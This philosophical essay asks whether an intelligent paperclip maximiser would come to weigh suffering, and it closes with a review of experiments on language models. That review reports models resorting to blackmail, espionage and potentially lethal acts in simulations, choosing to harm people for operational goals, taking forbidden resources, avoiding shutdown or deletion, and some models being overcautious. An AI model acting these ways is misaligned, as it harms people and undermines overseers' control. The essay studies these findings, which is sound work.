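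Dung leaves open whether just any rule could produce a superintelligence's full range of abilities. To refute the orthogonality thesis, he says, someone would have to show that an agent needs particular goals to have or learn certain abilities. Francis Heylighen tries to show something like this in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that any agent in the real world has far too many options to consider. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. Animals cope because their many values direct their attention to what is relevant, such as food and danger. An agent that judged everything by a single rigid goal would have no such filter. If its goal were to make paperclips, it couldn't even list everything that might interfere, which would include termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

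Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, because computers play it better than any human without examining every sequence and with no goal except winning. They can learn which positions are promising and so what to ignore. A maximiser would need an enormous number of learned filters like this, and some would probably be about termites, but it would have them only because they helped it make paperclips.

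Heylighen also argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn from human writing and absorb human values along with human knowledge. A system trained this way might well end up with some concern about suffering. But it would have acquired that concern from us, and an equally intelligent system could learn from something else and not acquire it.

### Moral truths that need not move everyone

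In the 2013 thread, Yudkowsky said that moral claims can be true, that it really is better to be moral than to maximise paperclips, and that happiness is objectively important. But he denied that these truths would motivate every mind that knew them. He didn't call himself a moral realist, because he thought that term suited people like Pearce, who believe in facts that would compel any mind.

On Yudkowsky's view, the word "better" refers to a particular standard, so whether one outcome is better than another is a question of fact and logic, like whether 91 is a prime number. The maximiser can answer it as well as we can, and it agrees that Plan B is better. But it acts on which plan is more "paperclippy", and it knows that is Plan A. It could therefore agree with its neighbours about every fact and still fight them over the factory.

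Another participant pointed out that many philosophers would call this moral realism, since Yudkowsky thinks that moral claims express beliefs and that some of them are true. He even comes close to holding that they are true whatever anyone wants. If we all took a pill that made us approve of torture, torture would still be bad by the standard that "bad" refers to now. Whether we have a word for this standard and care about it does depend on us.

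A realist can accept part of Yudkowsky's position without giving up much, because Brink and other externalists already believe that someone can know a moral truth and not be moved by it. If the neighbours' pain is bad, it is still bad when a machine ignores it, just as smoking is still dangerous when a smoker ignores the warnings.

Some realists would have to give up much more to accept Yudkowsky's account of what "better" means. Parfit thought there were reasons that don't depend on what an agent wants. If the neighbours' pain is such a reason for the maximiser, then the maximiser is failing to respond to it. On Yudkowsky's account, neither we nor the maximiser are mistaken, because closing the factory would be both better, as we say, and less paperclippy, as the maximiser says. A realist like Parfit will say that this leaves out the most important question, which is which of the two standards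 the maximiser should act on. Yudkowsky could reply that "should" refers to our standard, so the maximiser obviously should act on ours, but that the maximiser doesn't decide what to do by asking what it should do.

A realist can reject this account of "better" and still agree with Yudkowsky about what the maximiser will do. The realist must then give up premise 4 and the hope that a sufficiently clever machine will become good by itself, but can still believe that the machine ought to stop. Anyone who wants machines to act on moral truths would have to make them clever enough to discover those truths and also find a way to make them care about them.

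## What it takes for suffering to outweigh the gain

A machine that knew the moral truths and cared about them would still have to work out whether it ought to close the factory. Plan A makes 10,000 more paperclips than Plan B and causes 1,000 person-days of severe pain, or 10 extra paperclips per person-day. According to premise 5, the suffering at some point exceeds the value gained, measured on a common scale. We can assume that nobody needs the extra paperclips to hold paper together, so whether the premise is true depends on what else would make them valuable.

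### If only experience counts

Hedonists think that only experiences are good or bad in themselves. If they are right and the maximiser feels nothing, its extra paperclips have no value. The 1,000 days of pain therefore outweigh them, as would any smaller amount of pain.

The maximiser that whowhowho described in 2013 takes pleasure in making paperclips, so the calculation must include that pleasure as well as the pain. Let h be the pleasure it gets from each paperclip and s the badness of one day of severe pain, measured in the same units. Plan A adds 10,000h of pleasure and 1,000s of pain, so the suffering outweighs the gain if s is greater than 10h. If s is 1, the suffering outweighs the gain when h is less than 0.1.

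| Pleasure per paperclip (h) | Extra pleasure from Plan A | Pain from Plan A | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | B |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | B |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | equally good |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | A |

The size of the factory makes no difference as long as h and s stay the same, because the pleasure and the pain grow in proportion. A maximiser with an h of 1 could poison a continent at this rate and still feel more pleasure than pain. The suffering can start to outweigh the gain "at some point" only if h or s changes as the agent makes more paperclips. For example, the agent might get tired of them. If each paperclip gives it 1 unit of pleasure at first, and this halves with every million it makes, then h falls below 0.1 after four million, and each further paperclip causes it more pain than pleasure.

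### The utility monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar case against utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. He imagined "utility monsters", who gain far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. Utilitarianism seems to require us to sacrifice everyone to them, which Nozick thought unacceptable. A maximiser with an h of 1 is a utility monster to its neighbours. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this consequence and suggests that a world full of paperclips might be fine if the machine enjoyed it enough.

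*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that engineers could one day build minds like this. The paper calls them super-beneficiaries because they would get more well-being from the same resources than any human can. A designer could leave out boredom and tolerance, which limit how much people enjoy the same thing over and over.

A designer might also be able to make pleasure more intense. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, whereas no single meal or act of mating affects its reproduction as much. Shulman and Bostrom think natural selection may therefore have given us pains more intense than any of our pleasures. Natural selection wouldn't have shaped an engineered mind, so its pleasures might be as intense as our worst torments.

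How fast the agent runs also matters. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than ours, and that we should measure their well-being by how much time passes for them rather than by clock time. Suppose a maximiser with an h of 0.001 enjoys each paperclip for one minute. If its engineers make it run 1,000 times faster, that minute contains nearly 17 hours of enjoyment. Its h rises to 1, and Plan A becomes the better plan, although nothing has changed for the neighbours.

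A thousand copies of the slow machine, all enjoying the same paperclips, would produce the same total pleasure as the single ecstatic machine. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* complains that Shulman and Bostrom confuse a single mind that outweighs us with a crowd that outweighs us collectively. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who only adds up pleasure and pain, but it matters to anyone who thinks that small pleasures for many can't make up for severe pain for one. On that view, the thousand copies' pleasure couldn't outweigh such pain, though the ecstatic machine's might.

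Some philosophers would also weight each being's suffering and pleasure by its moral status. Shelly Kagan argues that the same suffering matters more in a being with higher status, which depends on psychological abilities. A brilliant maximiser's mild pleasure might then count for more than its neighbours' pain. Others hold that humans already have full moral status and that nothing could have more.

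All of this could also increase the suffering. Shulman and Bostrom mention that digital minds might be capable of misery far outside human experience. If Plan A's victims were minds like that, and s were 100, Plan B would be better even if h were 1.

A person can accept that Plan A produces the better total and still think it wrong. Many people believe it is wrong to poison one person for another's pleasure, however great the pleasure. If they are right, the maximiser ought to choose Plan B whether or not premise 5 is true, but the reason would be that such trades are forbidden, not that the suffering outweighs the gain.

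Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99% of all resources and humans got the rest, total well-being would be almost as high as if super-beneficiaries got everything. Humans might be at least 90% as satisfied as if they had kept everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. Plan B has a similar appeal, because it gives the happy maximiser 99% of the paperclips it could have had and spares the neighbours entirely. With h at 1, Plan A still has the higher total, by 9,000 units out of nearly a million. Someone unsure that the total is all that matters could reasonably give up that much.

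### If preferences count

Some philosophers think that well-being consists in getting what one wants. On their view, Plan A might be good for the maximiser even if it feels nothing, because it still wants paperclips. Many of these philosophers exclude some preferences, such as malicious ones, and some also exclude unreasonable ones, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Those who exclude unreasonable preferences would probably say that the maximiser gains nothing, since wanting a million useless paperclips looks a lot like wanting to count grass.

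Achievement might also count. On one account that Shulman and Bostrom discuss, the best achievements are challenging goals reached through an elaborate hierarchy of plans. A paperclip maximiser would be very good at this. But it's doubtful that Plan A is the greater achievement, since making 990,000 paperclips without poisoning anyone may well take more skill than making a million carelessly.

If the maximiser's preference does count, we need to know how strong it is compared with the neighbours' preference not to be in pain. Their utility functions don't contain this information, because each function's unit and zero point are arbitrary.

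Suppose Plan A would make 1,000 neighbours each suffer for one day, and each neighbour gives Plan B a utility of 1 and Plan A a utility of 0. If the maximiser's utility is the number of paperclips, Plan B lowers it by 10,000 and raises the neighbours' total utility by 1,000, so Plan A seems better. If the maximiser's utility is instead the number of paperclips in thousands, Plan B lowers it by only 10, the neighbours still gain 1,000, and Plan B seems much better. Nobody's preferences have changed, only the unit used for the maximiser's utility. Adding these utilities is like adding a price in pounds to a price in yen without knowing the exchange rate.

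Nothing could persuade the maximiser to settle for fewer paperclips, but this only compares its preference for paperclips with its other preferences, and it has none. It doesn't show that the preference is extremely strong, since a thermostat set to keep a room at 20 degrees also has only one target.

A possible solution is to normalise the utility functions by scaling them all to the same range. For instance, we could give each agent a utility of 1 for the plan it prefers and 0 for the other. The maximiser then loses 1 under Plan B and the neighbours gain 1,000 in total, so Plan B wins. But if one neighbour suffered for all 1,000 days, the result would be a tie, even though the total pain would be the same. And if the maximiser made 1,000 copies of itself, the 1,001 maximisers would outvote the 1,000 neighbours.

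We could instead set 0 and 1 at the worst and best outcomes each agent can imagine. On that scale, 10,000 paperclips would count for almost nothing to a maximiser whose best outcome is a galaxy full of them. This may be the answer we want, but we would get it only because the maximiser is so ambitious. The same 10,000 would count for much more if it wanted no more than a million.

Shulman and Bostrom object that methods like these can give a thermostat as much weight as a person. The methods also ignore the emotions we usually use to judge how badly someone wants something. Powerful agents also might not agree to cooperate on terms that gave them no more weight than the powerless. We could let agents bargain and give each one the weight it secures, but Shulman and Bostrom worry that this comes close to "might makes right".

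In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi showed that, under certain assumptions, the best way to combine several agents' utility functions is to multiply each by a weight and add up the results. His theorem gives us a reason to look for the weights but, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, it doesn't determine what they should be. If each neighbour has a weight of 1 and the maximiser's utility is again the number of paperclips, Plan B is better as long as the maximiser's weight is below 0.1.

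This is a problem for David Pearce's claim in the 2013 thread that an ideally rational agent wouldn't put its own weaker preference ahead of someone else's stronger one. The commenter khafra asked whether one has to be a moral realist to compare utilities across agents. Pearce said no, arguing that Jill, the slave-owner in his example, can take her slaves' stronger preference into account without believing in moral facts, just as she can take account of what she will want as a pensioner. That seems right, but she still needs a common scale to judge that the slaves' preference is stronger than hers. We can assume that other people feel roughly as we would in their place, but we can't assume this about a paperclip maximiser.

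Pearce would probably say that the strength of a preference depends on how it feels. An unfeeling maximiser's preference would then have no strength, so under Pearce's rule the neighbours' preference would come first. But the rule also applies to the neighbours. If the maximiser's delight were greater than their pain, they would be irrational, on Pearce's view, to put their own weaker preference first and try to close the factory.

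### Whether anything could make up for agony

The calculation with h and s assumes that enough pleasure can outweigh any pain. Some people think this is false of the worst suffering, and that no number of happy lives could justify inflicting a week of torture. On their view, a papercut has a finite value on the scale we use for pleasures, but agony doesn't.

If a genie offered people any amount of happiness on the condition that they first live through the life of every animal on a factory farm, many would refuse. Some think they would still refuse if they were perfectly rational. If they are right, that suggests no amount of happiness could compensate for this much suffering. But such refusals are weak evidence, because we are much better at imagining terrible pain than a trillion years of bliss.

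If the view is correct and the neighbours' pain is bad enough, Plan A is worse however much the maximiser enjoys its paperclips, so even a utility monster would have to stop. The suffering would outweigh the gain once the pain reached a certain intensity, even if it lasted only a few days. But the maximiser could avoid this by switching to a milder poison. The view also wouldn't settle what to do if the maximiser were itself in agony whenever it made fewer paperclips than it could, because both plans would then involve extreme suffering.

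A common objection starts with one person in agony for a day and proceeds by small steps. It seems worse for ten people to spend a day in very slightly milder pain, and worse again for a hundred people to have pain slightly milder than that. Repeating this eventually leads to a vast number of people with mild headaches, and if every step made things worse, the headaches are worse than the agony. But some amount of pleasure surely outweighs a mild headache. Enough pleasure could therefore outweigh all the headaches, and so the agony as well.

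Defenders of the view reply that one of the steps is mistaken. They think that at some level pain becomes so bad that the person would do anything to end it, and that no amount of bearable pain is as bad. Critics find it hard to believe that a tiny difference in intensity could matter so much.

Compensation can get steadily harder before it becomes impossible, though. Suppose we rate pain from 0 to 10, and making up for a day of pain at level x takes x/(8 − x) units of pleasure. This is 1 unit at level 4, 7 units at level 7, 79 at level 7.9 and 799 at level 7.99. At level 8, no amount is enough. The steep rise makes the step across the limit less surprising. It doesn't explain why the limit is at 8 rather than 9, but the difference between a child and an adult is real even though we can't say exactly when one becomes the other.

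Risk is a bigger problem. People swim in the sea despite a minute chance of a shark attack. If no amount of pleasure can outweigh agony, it's hard to see how an afternoon at the beach could be worth even a one-in-a-billion chance of it. This is why giving suffering absolute priority violates continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Plan B isn't completely safe either, since factories have accidents, so the maximiser might have to stop making paperclips altogether. A defender could say that we accept such risks only because we treat them as zero, and that we would feel differently if we knew that a shark would maul one of a billion swimmers. But we leave beaches open even though we know that sharks will maul some swimmers.

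### If the agent is unsure what matters

An agent might not know how bad pain is, or whether it is objectively bad at all. Suppose it gives probability q to the claim that a day of severe pain is as bad as 50 paperclips are good, and the remaining probability to the claim that only paperclips matter. The expected badness of a day of pain then equals the value of 50q paperclips. Plan A yields 10 extra paperclips per day of pain, so Plan B has the higher expected value if q is greater than 0.2. By this reasoning, an agent that is 70% sure that pain doesn't matter should still close the factory.

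The difficulty about a common scale applies here too, because the calculation assumes that a paperclip is worth the same whether or not pain matters. If paperclips were ten times as valuable when pain doesn't matter, q would have to be above about 0.71. Keeping their value fixed seems more natural, but neither view of pain requires it.

A pure paperclip maximiser chooses the plan that it expects to yield more paperclips, which is Plan A whatever the value of q. That value matters only to an agent that already wants to do what is objectively best.

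The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes an imaginary agent of this kind called Frederic, who wants nothing for its own sake except that things turn out as they should. He desires each outcome in proportion to how likely he thinks it is that it should happen. Evidence that pain matters would therefore change what he wants, but it would take more evidence than the expected-value calculation requires, because his desires don't depend on how much is at stake. With q at 0.3, he thinks it 70% likely that Plan A is the one that ought to happen, so he chooses Plan A.

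If Frederic were fairly sure that there ought to be as many paperclips as possible, he might spend centuries making them, and nobody watching could distinguish him from a paperclip maximiser. But he would want paperclips only because of this belief, and would stop wanting them if he lost it.

### The realist's wager

The result is very different if the alternative to pain being bad is that *nothing* matters. Plan B is better if pain is bad, and the extra paperclips are worthless if nothing matters. Since Plan A never has more value, even a q of one in a million is enough to favour Plan B.

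Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, argues that we should not base our actions on any theory that implies nothing matters, however probable the theory is. If a theory implies only that our choices matter less, he thinks we have to compare its probability, and how much is at stake if it is true, with those of its rivals.

Some people conclude that we should act as though moral realism were true even if it probably isn't. Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to this argument, called the realist's wager. According to Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, Yudkowsky held a version of it in 1997 in connection with superintelligence.

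*The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) argues that the principle Ross relies on conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to circular preferences. It also argues that nihilism, the view that nothing matters, is a serious problem for calculating expected value across moral theories. If nihilism is true, the two plans have no value at all, not even a value of zero, so one of the numbers needed for the average is missing. Even a tiny probability of nihilism might then leave the result undefined.

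Joe Carlsmith objects to the choices the wager leads to. He imagines an angel who knows whether there are moral facts over and above the natural world, as the strongest form of realism holds. She offers you a deal. If there are such facts, she will give you $100. If there aren't, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. Carlsmith thinks this is a terrible deal, but someone who accepts the wager and thinks strong realism is 1% likely and nihilism 99% likely has to take it, because the burning happens only if nothing matters.

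Such results can arise even if we give a little probability to the view that things matter in a purely natural world. Carlsmith describes someone who gives strong realism 10%, this middle view 1% and nihilism 89%. Martha offers this person two buttons. The red one saves one life if strong realism is true, and the blue one saves nine lives if it is false. By the wager's reasoning, the red button is better, because a 10% chance of saving one life that matters beats a 1% chance of saving nine such lives. Yet the blue button has a 90% chance of saving nine people, while the red one has only a 10% chance of saving anyone.

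Some wagerers would add that things matter *more* if strong realism is true. If they matter ten times as much, the red button is better even if the blue one saves 99 lives. Carlsmith points out that if we give a theory extra weight because more is at stake if it is true, there may be no reason to stop at realism. God's commands might matter more than realist moral facts, and we can invent a spaghetti monster whose commands matter more still. Reducing Suffering makes a similar point with a perfectly good Square Circle that will do unlimited good if we pray to it.

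Carlsmith also argues that nihilism doesn't imply indifference. If nothing matters, it isn't wrong to care about the children, and most people would go on caring. He compares such people to a tribe that still loves its temples although it no longer believes a god lives in them. A sorcerer offers to add a few bricks to the temples of two neighbouring tribes that still believe, if he can burn a thousand of the unbelievers' temples. The believers want to accept because no god will be harmed, but the unbelievers are horrified. Reducing Suffering likewise says that what happens in the world can still matter *to us* if realism is false.

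This objection works equally well for a paperclip maximiser. If it chose Plan B, it would lose 10,000 paperclips, and it cares about paperclips, whether or not they have objective value, as the unbelievers care about their temples. So we would be wrong to tell it that it has nothing to lose because the extra paperclips are worthless if there are no objective values.

The wager is more likely to influence the people who build such a machine. An engineer might think that a superintelligence will become moral by itself if realism is true, but will kill everyone if realism is false. If the engineer also believes that nothing matters unless realism is true, the wager implies that they can safely ignore the second possibility and switch the machine on, even if realism is only 1% likely, which would mean taking Martha's deal on everyone's behalf.

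## What tests of current AI systems show about goals and suffering

The experiments closest to this report's question used large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs learn to predict text by training on a very large amount of human writing, and their makers usually train them further to be helpful and avoid harm. Tests on LLMs can't establish premises 1, 2 or 5, because a machine's behaviour can't show what reasons there are or which reasons outweigh others. Premises 3 and 4 are about what a capable agent would come to know and do, so experiments could give evidence for or against them.

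### Points against pain

Biologists sometimes test whether an animal will put up with extreme temperatures to get better food. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method for nine LLMs. In its game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points. The researchers told each model to maximise its points, but also that picking 3 would bring "a momentary feeling of pain". They varied the stated intensity of the pain, either from 1 to 10 or from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", and ran each version 50 times. When they didn't mention pain, every model picked 3 every time.

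On the number scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly picked 3 when the pain was low and mostly avoided 3 when the pain was above some threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain. Llama 3.1 405B responded to the numbers, but when the scale used words instead, it kept collecting points however bad the pain was.

The first three models' choices don't show that an agent would give up its goal because of the suffering it causes. The pain was supposed to be the model's own, so the game tests v, the weight an agent gives its own pain, and not w, the weight it gives other people's. The instructions also set the goal of collecting points. Nobody knows what these models want for its own sake, if they want anything, so a model that stops collecting points hasn't necessarily given up a terminal goal.

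A model that avoids pain in these tests may only be doing what its training taught it. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three quarters of the runs with "extremely intense" pain, and in one refusal it said that it would not encourage self-harm. Keeling and colleagues suspect that safety training explains these refusals, as well as why some models avoided pain regardless of its intensity. But Claude 3 Opus refused in fewer than one run in ten when the pain was "excruciating", so it may have misread the scale.

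Keeling and colleagues don't claim that any of the models feels pain. They point out that a model might represent in detail how strongly pain motivates people, and use this to imitate them, without pain motivating the model. Yudkowsky described the maximiser's knowledge of happiness similarly. The game therefore gives some support to the part of premise 3 about knowing what suffering is, but very little to premise 4.

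Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, worried that models were reacting to the word "pain". They kept the game but replaced the pain with things that might matter more to a machine: less computing hardware, restricted abilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth version, picking 2 earned the model free time. Eight models played all six versions. The researchers found no trade-off in 26 of the 48 combinations of model and version, and only five showed the model's choices changing in a clear and orderly way as the stakes rose. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up points at any level of deletion above zero but showed no significant response to the other penalties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted low levels of deletion and refused from about the middle of the scale.

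The researchers also tested whether models avoided shutdown only to earn more points later, as a maximiser would. If so, telling them that this was the final round should have removed the motive. The results were inconsistent and didn't fit that explanation. These models look more like collections of separate habits than single-minded maximisers, so they are poor evidence about how a single-minded agent would respond to what it learns.

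### Whose pain the models register

Researchers can also look inside a model. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reused the questions from the points game to trace how one model arrives at its choice. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg looked for an internal representation of pain in 25 models from five families.

The researchers gave each model sentences about pain, including grief, humiliation and repeated failure as well as injury, and other sentences about things like fear, anger or sunlight on the skin. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets defines a direction in the space of its possible internal states. The researchers could then measure how far any new text moved the model's internal state in that direction. They computed similar directions for fear and for negative emotion in general.

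Next they used 420 short conversations. In some, a user insulted the model, rejected its work or threatened to shut it down. In others, the user was grieving, injured or otherwise distressed. The scores below are averages across the models, in standard deviations from each model's own mean.

| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
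| User suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |

The models detected the user's distress, since their scores for fear and negative emotion both rose. But their pain score was lower than the average of −0.35 in neutral conversations. It was lowest, at −1.43, when the user was in physical pain, for example from a kidney stone.

David Pearce argued that a mind which really understood agony would represent other people's agony the same way it represents its own. These models apparently don't, although they can discuss other people's pain at length. That is weak evidence that a system can learn a great deal about suffering without understanding it in the way Pearce thinks would motivate the system. Pearce could accept this result, because he thinks digital computers feel nothing and so can't understand agony. The measurement is also ambiguous, because the researchers took it just before the model replied,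 and the direction may track the pain of whoever is speaking rather than the model's own. They leave open whether the models feel anything.

In a further experiment, Tagliabue and colleagues strengthened the pain direction in three Qwen 2.5 models, which they had first retrained because the models would otherwise deny feeling pain. The models then had to choose between buttons, some of which deleted the user's photos, another model or the model itself. They chose such deletions in 51–94% of trials with the pain direction strengthened, compared with 0–5% without the strengthening, even when the button offered nothing in return. When the middle-sized model had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. Random changes of the same strength had far less effect.

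If the models were trying to escape something like pain, they should have pressed only the buttons that promised relief. The researchers conclude that strengthening the direction mostly disrupted the models' usual avoidance of harm. These results don't support Pearce's hope that feeling pain would make a machine kinder.

The same experiment bears on Railton's suggestion that moral and general learning are bound together, which could have made premise 4 true in practice. When the pain direction was strengthened, the middle-sized model's harm avoidance collapsed, but it still answered 69% of factual questions correctly, compared with 68.5% without the change. Railton could fairly reply that recalling facts is only a small part of intelligence, and that his claim was about how systems learn.

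### What the models would trade

In the two-plan example, w is an exchange rate between paperclips and other people's pain. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure exchange rates like this in real models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, for many pairs and in both orders. From the answers, they worked out a utility function for each model and checked how well it predicted the model's other choices.

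Larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest models preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X in fewer than 1% of the cases tested, and their preferences between gambles came closer to what expected utility theory requires than smaller models' did. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

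But greater coherence doesn't mean better values. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's answers that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They fitted curves on which going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much value as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Each extra life on such a curve counts for less than the one before, so there is no fixed exchange rate like w. Even a perfectly measured exchange rate would describe only what the model prefers, while Premise 5 needs a scale of how much things matter, whatever any one agent prefers.

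Larger models' utility functions also became more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text, which would explain the similarity without Michael Smith's idea that fully rational agents would converge on the same desires. The larger models were also less willing to accept futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. Bostrom would expect this of an agent protecting its goals, though Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that today's models resist having their values changed.

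*Utility Engineering* forced the models to choose between two outcomes. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the question about lives in different countries using a scale with a neutral midpoint, and GPT-4o valued all the lives equally. Without the midpoint, it ranked the countries. A model with no preference should choose at random when forced, so a stable ranking probably reflects a slight preference. But because the ranking disappeared when the model could answer "equal", it is weak evidence of how many lives the model would give up.

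Models may also not act on the preferences they state. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back. But the paper is about how such preferences can fail to work as incentives. Consistent answers are not enough to support Premise 4, which is about what an agent does.

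### Harm as a means to a goal

Some tests examine what models do when harming someone would help them reach a goal. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of what it calls agentic misalignment. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's account. Anthropic put models from several developers into simulated situations where they could act on their own and faced an obstacle to their goals. Models from every major developer it tested sometimes took harmful actions, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, acts that could have killed someone. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion. Some models noted that an act was wrong and then did it.

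If the models meant what they wrote, those cases count against premise 4, because the models judged the act wrong and did it anyway. An internalist can again answer that the judgement wasn't sincere. A model might also treat a simulated office as a story and write what a character in it would do. Neither reply helps the engineer much, who needs to know whether a machine that gives the right answers will act on them.

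*ManagerBench* (2025) comes closest to the choice between Plan A and Plan B. It has a model act as a manager and choose between an option that achieves an operational goal by harming people and a safe option that gets worse results. In a second set of cases, the harm falls only on objects. A strict maximiser would choose the effective option in both sets. An agent that minds suffering but not damage to objects would choose the safe option only when people would get hurt. An agent with a general habit of caution would choose the safe option in both sets.

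Many models consistently chose to harm people. Others avoided this but were overcautious, which makes it less likely that concern for people explained their choices. The models' assessments of how harmful each option was agreed with people's, so the researchers attribute the harmful choices to the models' priorities rather than a failure to recognize harm. This experiment separates premise 3 from premise 4 better than the others do, because the models could predict what people would call harmful, but many didn't act on that knowledge. A questionnaire of this kind can't show whether the models also knew that harm *matters*, which is part of premise 3.

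A model's conduct can also depend on how much it has to lose. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put 11 models into a simulation in which they needed resources to survive. The models could share, take a permitted amount, take more than they needed, or use a forbidden supply that humans depended on. Some behaved well throughout, others exploited whatever they could, and a third group changed with the circumstances. Many behaved worse when resources were scarce. These models may still have had some concern for the humans, because an agent with a low w protects people only when it has to give up little to do so. Good behaviour in easy conditions therefore doesn't show whether w is high enough. To improve the models' behaviour, Mohammadi and Yavari added a mechanism that models guilt and satisfaction. If engineers have to add something like guilt, then the models' intelligence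 didn't produce it.

These results don't show what rationality requires, since people who disagree about premise 1 can accept the same figures. Bentham's Bulldog could add that the failures of present models don't refute the argument from great intelligence, because that argument was about far more intelligent agents.

### Whether more capable models behave better

There is some evidence that models behave better as they become more capable, which would make that last reply more persuasive. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite recent studies in which the more capable current models tended to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, though a few capable ones were not.

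Myers and Everett attribute the trend mainly to deliberate and expensive safety training. They say that capable models that lack this training, or have been retrained to remove its effects, don't show the same agreement with human morality. If so, the trend reflects what engineers did and doesn't support the idea that intelligence brings moral motivation. It doesn't refute that idea either, since learning from human writing may already have given every model some human concerns. To separate the effects of intelligence from those of training, someone would have to make a system much more capable without teaching it morality, directly or through human writing, and then see whether it came to care about suffering. None of these experiments meets that condition, because all the models in them learned from human writing.

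### What people expect of a clever machine

Myers and Everett's own experiments were on people, so they are evidence about human expectations and not about any of the five premises. In nine studies with about 3,900 participants, they asked whether people in Britain expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. In one study, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, whose intelligence experts had rated as extremely high or very low. Participants rated the intelligent version of both Tom and the AI as more moral. In another study, a sudden breakthrough made Tom or OmegaAI far more intelligent. Participants rated both as more moral after the breakthrough, and the increase was larger for the AI.

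This might only mean that people reasonably expect a cleverer machine to know more about right and wrong. So Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence (such as understanding moral norms and predicting harm) and moral motivation (such as wanting to help others and avoid hurting them). They also told participants to treat intelligence as only the ability to achieve one's goals. Participants expected the cleverer agent to have more of both, although the effect on competence was larger.

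The definition these participants saw was close to the LessWrong side's narrow sense of "rational", but they still expected an agent that was better at achieving its goals to care more about other people. When Myers and Everett asked directly how a sudden increase in intelligence would change OmegaAI, participants on average expected it to become more trustworthy and more dangerous.
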